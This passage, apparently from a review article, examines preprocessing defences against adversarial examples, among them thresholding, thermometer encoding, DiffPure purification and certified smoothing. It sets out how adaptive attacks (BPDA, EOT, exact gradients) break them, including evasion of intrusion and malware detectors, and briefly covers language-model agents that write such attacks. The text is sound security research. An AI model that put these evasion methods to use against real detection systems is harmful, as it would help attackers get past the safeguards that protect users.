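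Designers still tend to choose thresholds for accuracy. *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators* (2025) places them at percentiles of the data because this is more accurate than spacing them evenly, although it needs more complex hardware. Coutinho and colleagues suggest placing thresholds away from the training data, or training on adversarial examples that take the thresholds into account, but they haven't tested either idea. The first would be hard to apply to photographs, where Chen and colleagues found no gaps between the common colours.

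### Detecting hostile network traffic

Weightless networks could also be used for intrusion detection, where a cheap device may have to check heavy traffic quickly. Coutinho and colleagues tested WiSARD and Bloom WiSARD on three public datasets, Bot-IoT, CICIDS and UNSW-NB15. Each record describes an exchange between machines using features such as packet counts and durations, which they scaled to between 0 and 1. They averaged the results over both ways of placing thresholds, 1 to 32 bits per feature, and several tuple sizes.

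These are the averages for WiSARD:

| Perturbation | Fall in accuracy | Hostile records classified as normal | Normal records classified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on a substitute network, L∞ 0.3 | 35.89 points | 47.86% | 55.20% |
| Random noise, L2 3 | 27.02 points | 32.46% | 61.17% |
| Random noise, L∞ 0.3 | 24.48 points | 31.52% | 55.65% |

Random noise does far more damage here than on MNIST, partly because it is stronger. The L∞ noise is three times as large. The L2 noise has the same length of 3, but a traffic record has only 80 features, far fewer than the values in an image, so the noise comes to about 0.34 per feature when spread evenly.

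Accuracy alone can hide these failures. When WiSARD only had to separate normal from hostile records on CICIDS, its accuracy after perturbation was 84.18%, yet it classified 85.17% of the hostile records as normal. It may have missed some of these before the perturbation too. When Bloom WiSARD had to name the type of attack, its average accuracy on CICIDS rose by 17.76 points under perturbation, even though the model missed 87.60% of attacks. This can happen when most records are normal. If 900 of 1,000 records are normal, a detector that classifies every record as normal is 90% accurate but misses all 100 attacks.

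Coutinho and colleagues warn that the altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send, and describe the tests as stress tests of the classifier. They changed every feature freely, but many features depend on each other. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes, for example, that the number of packets in an exchange constrains the bytes per packet.

This probably inflates the results a good deal. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) says that success rates on feature lists systematically overestimate what attacks can achieve with real traffic. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), enforcing such constraints reduced the severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%.

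Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, altered only the 42 features that an attacker can control, such as the size and timing of the packets they send. He used a corrected release of CICIDS because the original contains systematic labelling errors. Even when an attacker could roughly double a typical feature, four other detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of hostile records.

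Two of those detectors were collections of decision trees, which compare features with thresholds much as WiSARD does. Zaro attacked them by trying values just below and just above the thresholds within reach, and both still caught 99.7%. Thresholds alone therefore don't make a detector fragile. The models, data and perturbation scales all differ, so this result doesn't show how WiSARD would perform under the same restrictions. Coutinho and colleagues list that test as future work.

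## Purification with diffusion models

A defender thresholding an MNIST digit knows which values to restore. A pixel in a photograph has no obvious right value, but a model trained on many photographs can estimate which whole images are plausible. Purification uses such a model to regenerate the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed DiffPure, the version that most later studies attack, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

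### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure starts partway through that process, from a noisy copy of the submitted image:

1. The system mixes the input x with Gaussian noise z, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* goes from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise).
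2. The diffusion model runs back from t* to 0 in small steps of length h. Each step replaces the current image x with x + ½βh(x + 2s) + √(βh) · z, where β is the noise rate at that time and z is fresh noise. The network supplies s, its estimate of the direction in which the image becomes more probable.
3. The base classifier classifies the result.

Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, or roughly 100 and 150 steps of a 1,000-step model. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture.

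DiffPure has the same aim as thresholding, which is to give the classifier the same input with or without the attack. The two are even closely related mathematically. Take pixels that are black or white with equal probability, independently of their neighbours, and add noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the original value, given a noisy value y, is

1 / (1 + e^(−(2y − 1)/(2σ²)))

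This is the S-shaped curve that Chen and colleagues used as a smooth substitute for a threshold at 0.5. But DiffPure draws a random value instead of taking the best estimate. With the CIFAR-10 noise level, which is about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel that an attacker had raised to 0.3 would come out white about 13% of the time. A binariser would always return it to black. (A real diffusion model also looks at the neighbours, so it would do better than this.)

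DiffPure has no equivalent of the binariser's certificate. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer, but at t* = 0.1 a particular image and its attacked version can still be far apart. The noise is about five times as large as a change of 8/255 to one value. But a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations of the noise, so someone who knew the perturbation could nearly always tell whether it was there. The defence therefore depends on the denoiser ignoring the perturbation that remains in the noisy image.

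Their other theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound grows with the amount of noise, which explains why too much noise does harm. It is never smaller than the perturbation, though, so it doesn't explain why purification should help.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues attacked 512 images from each dataset with AutoAttack, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications. The last column gives the best adversarially trained network in their comparison that used the same type of classifier and no extra training data.

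| Images and budget | Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

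DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks it had not been prepared for. On CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained against L∞ changes kept 49.0% accuracy under L∞ changes, 19.2% under L2 changes of length 1 and 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks, without retraining the classifier.

Two of the original results suggest caution about DiffPure's robustness. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the attack, at 81.40% under BPDA and 70.64% under AutoAttack. Much of the apparent robustness also came from randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

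### Getting a gradient through a hundred steps

DiffPure contains no step function, so an attacker can in principle compute its exact gradient. The difficulty is memory. Software normally stores the intermediate results of every network pass until it has computed the gradient, and DiffPure makes about 100 passes through a large network. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. Attackers have four ways around this:

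- BPDA skips the purifier when computing the gradient and treats it as the identity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this suits blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but not diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation that runs the purification in the opposite direction. It reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant, but numerical errors can spoil the gradient.
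- A surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes an exact gradient through this shorter purifier and uses it against the full one.
- Checkpointing stores only the image at each step. On the way back, the attacker recomputes each network pass when its gradient is needed, trading time for memory.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with a surrogate one. Under the same kind of attack, PGD with gradients averaged over random purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack with the surrogate gradient still left accuracy at 63.60%, so it was a poor test of this randomised defence.

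BPDA could also hide large differences between purifiers. GDMP, a relative of DiffPure, steers each denoising step towards the submitted image so that less detail is lost. Lee and Kim tested it with and without this guidance:

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

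The three versions look equally robust under BPDA. Under an attack with a better gradient, the version most accurate on clean images has almost no robustness, presumably because keeping its output close to the input image also preserves the perturbation.

Lee and Kim also used DiffPure to purify the inputs to an adversarially trained network. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination helps, but under the stronger attack, purification lowered the network's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had likewise lowered accuracy under attack.

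DiffPure's ImageNet figure barely moved, from 40.93% to 38.71% with a ResNet-50. That attack took only 20 steps, though, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

*ADBM* (2024) later tested DiffPure using checkpointing and reported 45.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what Lee and Kim had found with their approximation.

### One run or many

These figures come from purifying each finished adversarial image once. But the noise is different every time, so the same image may fail on one run and pass on the next. If the system gets an image wrong on 10% of runs, a single test will probably count that image as robust. An attacker who can submit it ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of causing at least one error.

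The defender can respond by purifying ten copies of each input and taking the majority answer. At a 10% error rate, the chance that five or more copies are wrong is below 0.2%. Voting stops helping once the error rate passes 50%, because adding copies then makes a wrong majority more likely.

A single-run accuracy of 50% can lead to very different results over repeated tries. If half the images always fail and the rest never do, accuracy after ten tries is still 50%. If every image fails half the time, accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

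Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured all three kinds of accuracy with exact gradients. They had found faults in every earlier program that used checkpointing to compute such gradients. Some probably rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward passes, so the gradient was for a slightly different computation. Others averaged too few random purifications or omitted the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

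The table lists the main results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Some rows use different classifiers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | Gradient | What counts as correct | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One run | 70.64% | not tested |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One run | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One run | 48.05% | 19.53% |
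| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All of 20 runs on the final image | 30.86% | 10.55% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All of 10 runs at every step of the attack | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 runs | 39.45% | 16.80% |

On a single run, attacks with exact gradients lower DiffPure's accuracy only slightly more than attacks with the surrogate, although Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps in that test. Most of the further drop in accuracy comes from counting repeated tries.

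The 17.19% comes from an attack that took up to 100 steps, tested ten purifications at each step and stopped at the first error, so an image had up to 1,000 chances to be misclassified. An image with an error rate of 0.1% per run would be misclassified at least once in 1,000 runs about 63% of the time. An attacker with a private copy of the system could find such an error, but the deployed system would draw new noise and probably classify the image correctly.

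The figure is more relevant where failed attempts carry no penalty. Kassis and colleagues mention spam and phishing filters, whose attackers can resubmit as often as they like. A test with a fixed number of tries better matches a login system that blocks a user after ten failures.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and eight purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell much further than in the earlier test. With the WideResNet-50-2 classifier, it was 12.11% when an error on any of the eight purifications counted as a failure and 29.69% under a majority vote, compared with the original 44.39%. With DeiT-S, the two figures were 21.09% and 32.81%.

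### Smooth perturbations

With a majority vote, DiffPure still kept some accuracy against L∞ attacks. Kassis and colleagues suggest this is because such attacks usually change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours, and random noise easily masks such changes. They therefore designed an attack that alters whole regions smoothly.

Their attack passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The attacker learns separate weights for every pixel, along with a direct change δ to the image, by minimising

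loss + c · max(d − 0.05, 0)

The loss falls as the defended system moves towards a wrong answer. The distance d is measured with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. The second term penalises a change only when d exceeds a threshold, set at a level that earlier work had found hard to notice.

Under this attack, with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy with two CIFAR-10 classifiers. On ImageNet, it kept 0.00% with all three classifiers tested. Combining it with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier didn't help, as accuracy was 0.78%.

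These results have no L∞ budget, so they don't lower the figures at 8/255. But they undermine the claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks, which was its main advantage over adversarial training.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The denoiser is a neural network, and an attacker who follows the gradient through it is searching for inputs that make it produce a misleading image. This explains what the attack optimises, but only experiments can show how successful it will be within a given budget.

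### What may survive

DiffPure still keeps 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a majority vote, while an undefended network keeps none at that budget. But the 39.45% is an upper bound from 256 images, and adversarial training does better. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.56% under AutoAttack and 69.97% under PGD. An adversarially trained network also gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker. The accuracy in Lee and Kim's comparison is no longer the record, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues at the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

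The gap is smaller on ImageNet. DiffPure reaches 29.69% with WideResNet-50-2, compared with 39.25% for the adversarially trained network of that type in the original comparison. With DeiT-S, the figures are 32.81% for DiffPure and 35.50% for the adversarially trained network.

Randomness and length do greatly increase the computation an attack needs. An attack of 100 steps that averages ten purifications of 100 passes each needs 100,000 passes through the diffusion model for one photograph, not counting the gradient computation. A 100-step PGD attack on an ordinary network needs 100 passes through the classifier. The defence also needs more computation, since a vote over ten copies takes about 1,000 passes per input, and Nie and colleagues already considered a single purification too slow for real-time use.

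The same computational demands weaken the tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA because exact gradients take too much computation, and leaves a rival purifier out of the adaptive test because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible. They provide evidence that removing randomness makes a defence easier to test without weakening one that is truly robust.

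*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested DiffPure-style defences against an attacker who knows the random draws. It concluded that these defences depend on randomness to avoid effective attacks and can't really remove perturbations. This agrees with the sharp fall in robustness that Nie and colleagues saw without fresh noise. The remaining robustness still has some value because an attacker normally can't predict the noise, but the defender then has to prevent repeated attempts or use extra computation to take a vote over several runs.

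Newer purifiers claim much better results. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adjust the image repeatedly towards a target built from two denoised versions:

target = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

The coarse version u_c comes from heavy noise, which hides more of the perturbation, and the fine version u_f comes from light noise, which preserves more detail. When γ is above 1, the target goes past the fine version to bring out detail that heavy noise destroys.

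On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 88.27% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with an approximate gradient. When they used the full gradient with AutoAttack on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.09%. A hybrid that also uses a model trained on adversarial perturbations reached 87.50% in that test. It reached 90.10% under the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%.

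These figures would be well above the adversarial training results if they held up. But all of them come from the designers, and Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack much weaker than a long PGD attack against purifiers. A similar claim has already failed for MimicDiffusion, which draws a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. It reported 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues restored the missing guidance gradient and reduced this to 25.78% under a vote over 128 runs, and to 2.73% when a single wrong run counted as a failure. The 71.09% is therefore a more cautious estimate for the basic TARO method, and even that could fall under a stronger attack.

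### Certified variants

A purifier can provide a certificate if the defender accepts a vote over many noisy copies. In denoised smoothing, the system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each copy, denoises it and classifies it. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning class, with p above one half, no L2 change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, the certified radius is about 0.58.

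The system can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) says that existing methods usually keep this chance below 0.1%, but need thousands to tens of thousands of network passes per image. More denoising steps don't necessarily help, because they introduce extra randomness. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that this lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet.

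On MNIST with σ = 0.25, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that a pretrained denoising system has a certified accuracy of 92.0% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 90.2% at 0.75. A classifier trained specifically to give consistent answers under noise reached 96.0% at 0.75. Certified accuracy drops to zero for both at a radius of 1.0, probably because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an input all receive the same label, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about 0.95.

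An L2 certificate guarantees only a small L∞ radius. On a 784-pixel digit, an L2 radius of 0.75 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.027 per pixel. Chen and colleagues certified nearly all MNIST digits at 0.10 with simple rounding. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74.

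## What the cases share and where they differ

The defences range from rounding, which takes one comparison per pixel, to purifying a photograph, which takes about a hundred passes through a large neural network. Both of these, and most of the defences in between, looked strong in early tests but much weaker once attackers targeted the preprocessing and the classifier together. The table gives the share of inputs each system still classified correctly or, for feature squeezing, the share of attacks it stopped.

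| Case | Transformation | Data | Norm | Fixed or weak attack | Stronger attack | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned digits | Otsu's threshold | MNIST | L∞, then L0 | 99.24% | 20% after 7 pixel flips | Resistance to faint grey noise |
| Feature squeezing | One bit and a median filter | MNIST | L2 | 98.15% | 32% | Resistance at L∞ 0.3 |
| Thermometer encoding | Thermometer code, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Less than adversarial training keeps alone |
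| Binarised networks | Threshold at 0.5 | MNIST | L∞ 0.3 | 91.2% | 64% | Up to 64%, but 3% in L2 |
| Discretised photographs | Halftoning | Small photographs | L∞ | 57.23% | 9.53% | Little on photographs, certificates on MNIST |
| Weightless networks | One threshold per pixel | MNIST | L∞ 0.15, then L2 3 | Over 91% | 38% | Certificates for inputs far from every threshold |
| Diffusion purification | DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 81.40% | 39.45% | Up to 39.45% with a majority vote |

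Several rows compare results from different networks, images or budgets, so the size of each drop is only a rough guide. The stronger attack isn't always the strongest known. Turning up the settings of an ordinary attack cut the feature-squeezing figure to 3%, and the gradient-free search by Li and colleagues cut the thermometer figure to about 8%.

How much protection survived depends mostly on the data and the norm. A threshold still gives some protection on MNIST under an L∞ budget because few pixels lie near it, and part of that protection is provable. Rounding kept very little on photographs, where many values lie near any threshold. DiffPure doesn't need a gap between common values, so it still gives some protection on photographs, but no proof supports the 39.45% figure.

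### Three figures for one threshold

Wang and colleagues report 91.2% accuracy on thresholded MNIST under attack, Chen and colleagues report 75 to 81%, and Schott and colleagues report 64%. The L∞ budget was 0.3 in the last two and probably in the first.

Training explains only a small part of the gap. Chen and colleagues got 75.39% by adding a binariser to an ordinary network and 80.91% after retraining it on binarised digits, a gain of about 5.5 points. Schott and colleagues also trained on binarised digits, so on that basis their network should be near 81%. Accuracy on clean digits explains little either, since it was between 98.5% and 99.1% for all the classifiers.

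The attacks differed much more. Wang and colleagues report only PGD. Chen and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth curve in place of the threshold. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and counted a digit as an error if any of them succeeded. This can give a much lower accuracy than any single attack does. If two attacks each fool a network on 30% of digits, but never on the same ones, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone and 40% under the two combined. The counting method mattered less here, because the best single L∞ attack had already reduced accuracy to 67%.

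That leaves a gap of 14 points between 67% and 81%, which must come from the networks or from how well each attack searched. The search could account for most of it, since PGD overestimated the accuracy of Jia and Rinard's networks by 10 to 14 points, and subtracting that from 80.91% gives between 67 and 71%. This is only suggestive, because their networks were of a different kind. Running one set of attacks on all three networks would show how much of the gap comes from the search. Until then, 64% is the best-tested figure, and 91.2% is the accuracy under one attack.

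### Nine defences from one conference

The seven cases could be an unlucky selection, so it helps to look at a group that someone chose by a rule. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine. They attacked each one within the budget that its designers had chosen:

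| Defence | How it works | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Preprocessing | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Preprocessing | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Preprocessing | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Preprocessing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Preprocessing | MNIST | 55% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random changes inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
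| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detector | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Adversarial training | Training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The figures for thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defence without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues count six defences as completely broken and one, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. All seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. However, the cascade version's 15% accuracy was measured at half the usual perturbation budget, and the original claim was only 16%.

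Five of the seven broken defences used preprocessing, and no preprocessing defence withstood the attacks. One of the input transformations was bit-depth reduction, which feature squeezing also uses. The survey left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

### Why the early figures were too high

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step function, as thresholding and thermometer encoding do. A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the defence is random. A vanishing or exploding gradient becomes far too small or too large as it passes through a very long computation. Diffusion purification is both random and long, which helps explain why it took several attempts to evaluate correctly.

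BPDA deals with shattered gradients. For long computations, the attacker can instead restrict the search to images that the defence doesn't change. If g is the defence, the attacker looks for a smooth function h such that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

and then searches over z instead of over images. The defence has no effect on any image the search can produce, so the attacker no longer needs its gradient. The attack on bank cheques used the same fact without any gradient, since a binariser doesn't change an image that is already black and white.

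Random defences need a different method, expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a transformation that the defence draws at random. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all possible draws, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(F(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓ L(F(t(x)))]

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient through each, and follows the average gradient. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel is +5 under half the possible transformations and −3 under the other half. The average slope is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. A single draw gives the right direction half the time, but the average of 10 draws gives it about 83% of the time, and the average of 100 draws about 99%.

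Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used a longer attack, averaging ten gradients at every step, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

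Random resizing and padding enlarges a 299 by 299 photograph to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. When its designers attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, but an EOT attacker needs only a sample of them at each step. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, again counting an attack as successful only if the system got the image wrong ten times out of ten. The attack that made the random binariser in feature squeezing much weaker used the same idea on a smaller scale, by targeting several thresholds at once.

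EOT succeeds only if a single perturbation works under most of the defence's random draws. Such a perturbation evidently existed for resizing and padding. DiffPure alters an image much more heavily, and with majority voting it still had 39.45% accuracy against attacks that averaged over the randomness.

An attack's success also depends on how robust the base classifier F is, because a good gradient helps only if there are adversarial examples to find. Preprocessing restricts which inputs F can receive, but an ordinary F is usually still fragile on the inputs that remain. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces a submitted digit with the closest image that a trained generator can produce, on the theory that adversarial examples lie outside the generator's range. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples within that range. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged and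 have 0% accuracy against them.

The real version doesn't find the closest image exactly, and its errors make many attacks fail. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images, so the table gives 55% accuracy. That accuracy comes from the imprecise search, and a better implementation of the defence might be less robust. PixelDefend, which moves an image to a more probable one nearby, had a reported robust accuracy of 46%, which fell to 9% under adaptive attack. Combining it with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

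Finally, a defence can pass a test that runs only known attacks by stopping those attacks, which is much easier than removing the harmful inputs. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector, which compares an input's distances to its neighbours, missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Feature squeezing failed in the same way.

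Evidence from fixed attacks is still common. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. Their perturbations moved the click off the correct button in 73 to 75% of cases. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut this to between 13% and 21%, but lowered accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 5 points. Ran and Zhao label the test non-adaptive and don't offer it as proof of a defence. But the drop looks much like the early results for the defences in the table, and it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker adapted the attack to the preprocessing.

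### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

After 2018, designers of defences began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences whose designers had tried such attacks, and got past all thirteen. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

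This is a stronger criticism than the one from 2018. Once an attack has failed, a designer has little reason to look for a better one, unlike an outsider who wants to break the defence. Designers can therefore run attacks that are adaptive in form and still stop too early.

Standard adaptive attacks still defeat simple filters. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested twelve preprocessing settings on a system with two classifiers. A small classifier on the user's device answers when it is confident, and otherwise the device sends the image to a larger one in the cloud. The attacker tries to lower the small classifier's confidence so that too many images go to the cloud and slow the service for everyone.

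Without an attack, the device sent 46.3% of 1,000 test images to the cloud. PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised this to 99.9%. The twelve preprocessing settings were three strengths each of JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (to 7, 6 and 5 bits) and random noise, plus a median filter, random resizing and padding, and bit-depth reduction combined with the median filter. Strong JPEG compression worked best against a fixed attack, but it lowered the share only to 85.6%, undoing about a quarter of the attack's effect. Against adaptive attacks that used BPDA or EOT, the device sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud under every setting.

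The 99.8% is the share of images sent to the cloud, not the share answered wrongly. The filters also had very little chance, because without preprocessing a budget of 0.5/255 was already enough to send almost every image to the cloud, and the attacker had about sixteen times that. At 5 bits per channel, neighbouring thresholds are about 8/255 apart, so the attacker could change the rounded value of practically every pixel. With a single threshold, most pixels are too far from it for the attacker to flip, but Gu and colleagues didn't test one. Their result is good evidence against mild filters at the usual budget for small photographs, but weak evidence about binarised text.

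The filters did harm on clean images, too, lowering the small classifier's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raising the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. They therefore added to the load on the cloud they were meant to protect.

The identity was a good enough substitute for compression and mild rounding because they change an image very little, but it can fail badly on coarser transformations. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) put speech through neural codecs before a speech recogniser. A neural codec compresses sound by replacing its features with the nearest entries in a series of learned codebooks, so it discretises many values at once.

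A fixed attack with a budget of 0.001 raised Whisper's word error rate, roughly the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, from 5.25% to 38.46%, and one codec brought it back down to 10.53%. With five times the budget, an adaptive attack that used BPDA with the identity and averaged over random noise produced an error rate of only 7.10% on the same codec. The adaptive attack did less damage, even though the attacker knew more and could change more, because it failed to search through the codebooks. The adaptive test also used half as many recordings, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

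Prescott and colleagues then replaced each choice of codebook entry with an average of all the entries, weighted towards the nearest. Chen and colleagues had used the same kind of substitute for rounded pixels. The new attack made much more progress and caused considerably more errors for codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks. It also largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number, which a designer might have chosen based on the earlier tests. This attack still used one fixed setting for all codecs, so stronger attacks may exist.

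### Attacks written by language models

Researchers can now test the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Some of the defences were written as exercises, and the rest are code from published defences.

Their agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on the exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on research code, which is often harder to read and run. These results are from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

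A 21% success rate is low, but it contradicts the strong form of the claim, because no person designed the attacks that broke those defences. If the rate rises, attackers will need less expertise. Designers would also benefit, because they could have a model try to break a defence before publishing it.

### When the attacker knows less

Nearly all these results assume an attacker who knows the transformation and can compute gradients or make thousands of queries. Many real attackers can do neither. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the network's weights, but think a convincing defence should withstand someone who knows the design and training method and can submit queries. They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, which is reasonable because attackers choose how much they compute on their own machines. But the operator of a system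 can count and block the queries sent to it, and the attack on bank cheques needed more than 10,000 queries per cheque.

Attacks can fail much more often when the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, perturbed photographs so that a face recognition system would no longer match them to the right person. The attacker knew the recognition network but not the program that finds and crops the face. One attack succeeded on every image when the system used the cropping program the attacker expected, but on only 22% when it used a different one. With another pair of programs, the same attack succeeded 99% of the time, so the protection depends heavily on which two programs are paired. Changing the resizing method made little difference.

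The attacker can respond by optimising over several possible preprocessors at once, much as EOT averages over random ones. In tests by Croft and colleagues, this improved transfer by up to 27%.

The most practical case for secret preprocessing comes from Gmail. Its malware detection relied partly on Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type and sends it to the right scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the start, middle and end of the file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files while keeping them usable. Google had published the network's exact weights, so this was a white-box attack.

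They then looked for a private version of the network that would resist attacks computed on public ones. Retraining the network helped at first. With 10 changed bytes, attacks computed on one substitute network succeeded 35% of the time, but training more substitutes brought the rate back up. Reading the bytes from secret positions helped more, but an attacker who trained thousands of substitutes, each with different positions, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending test files to the system to narrow down the positions reduced the attacker's work.

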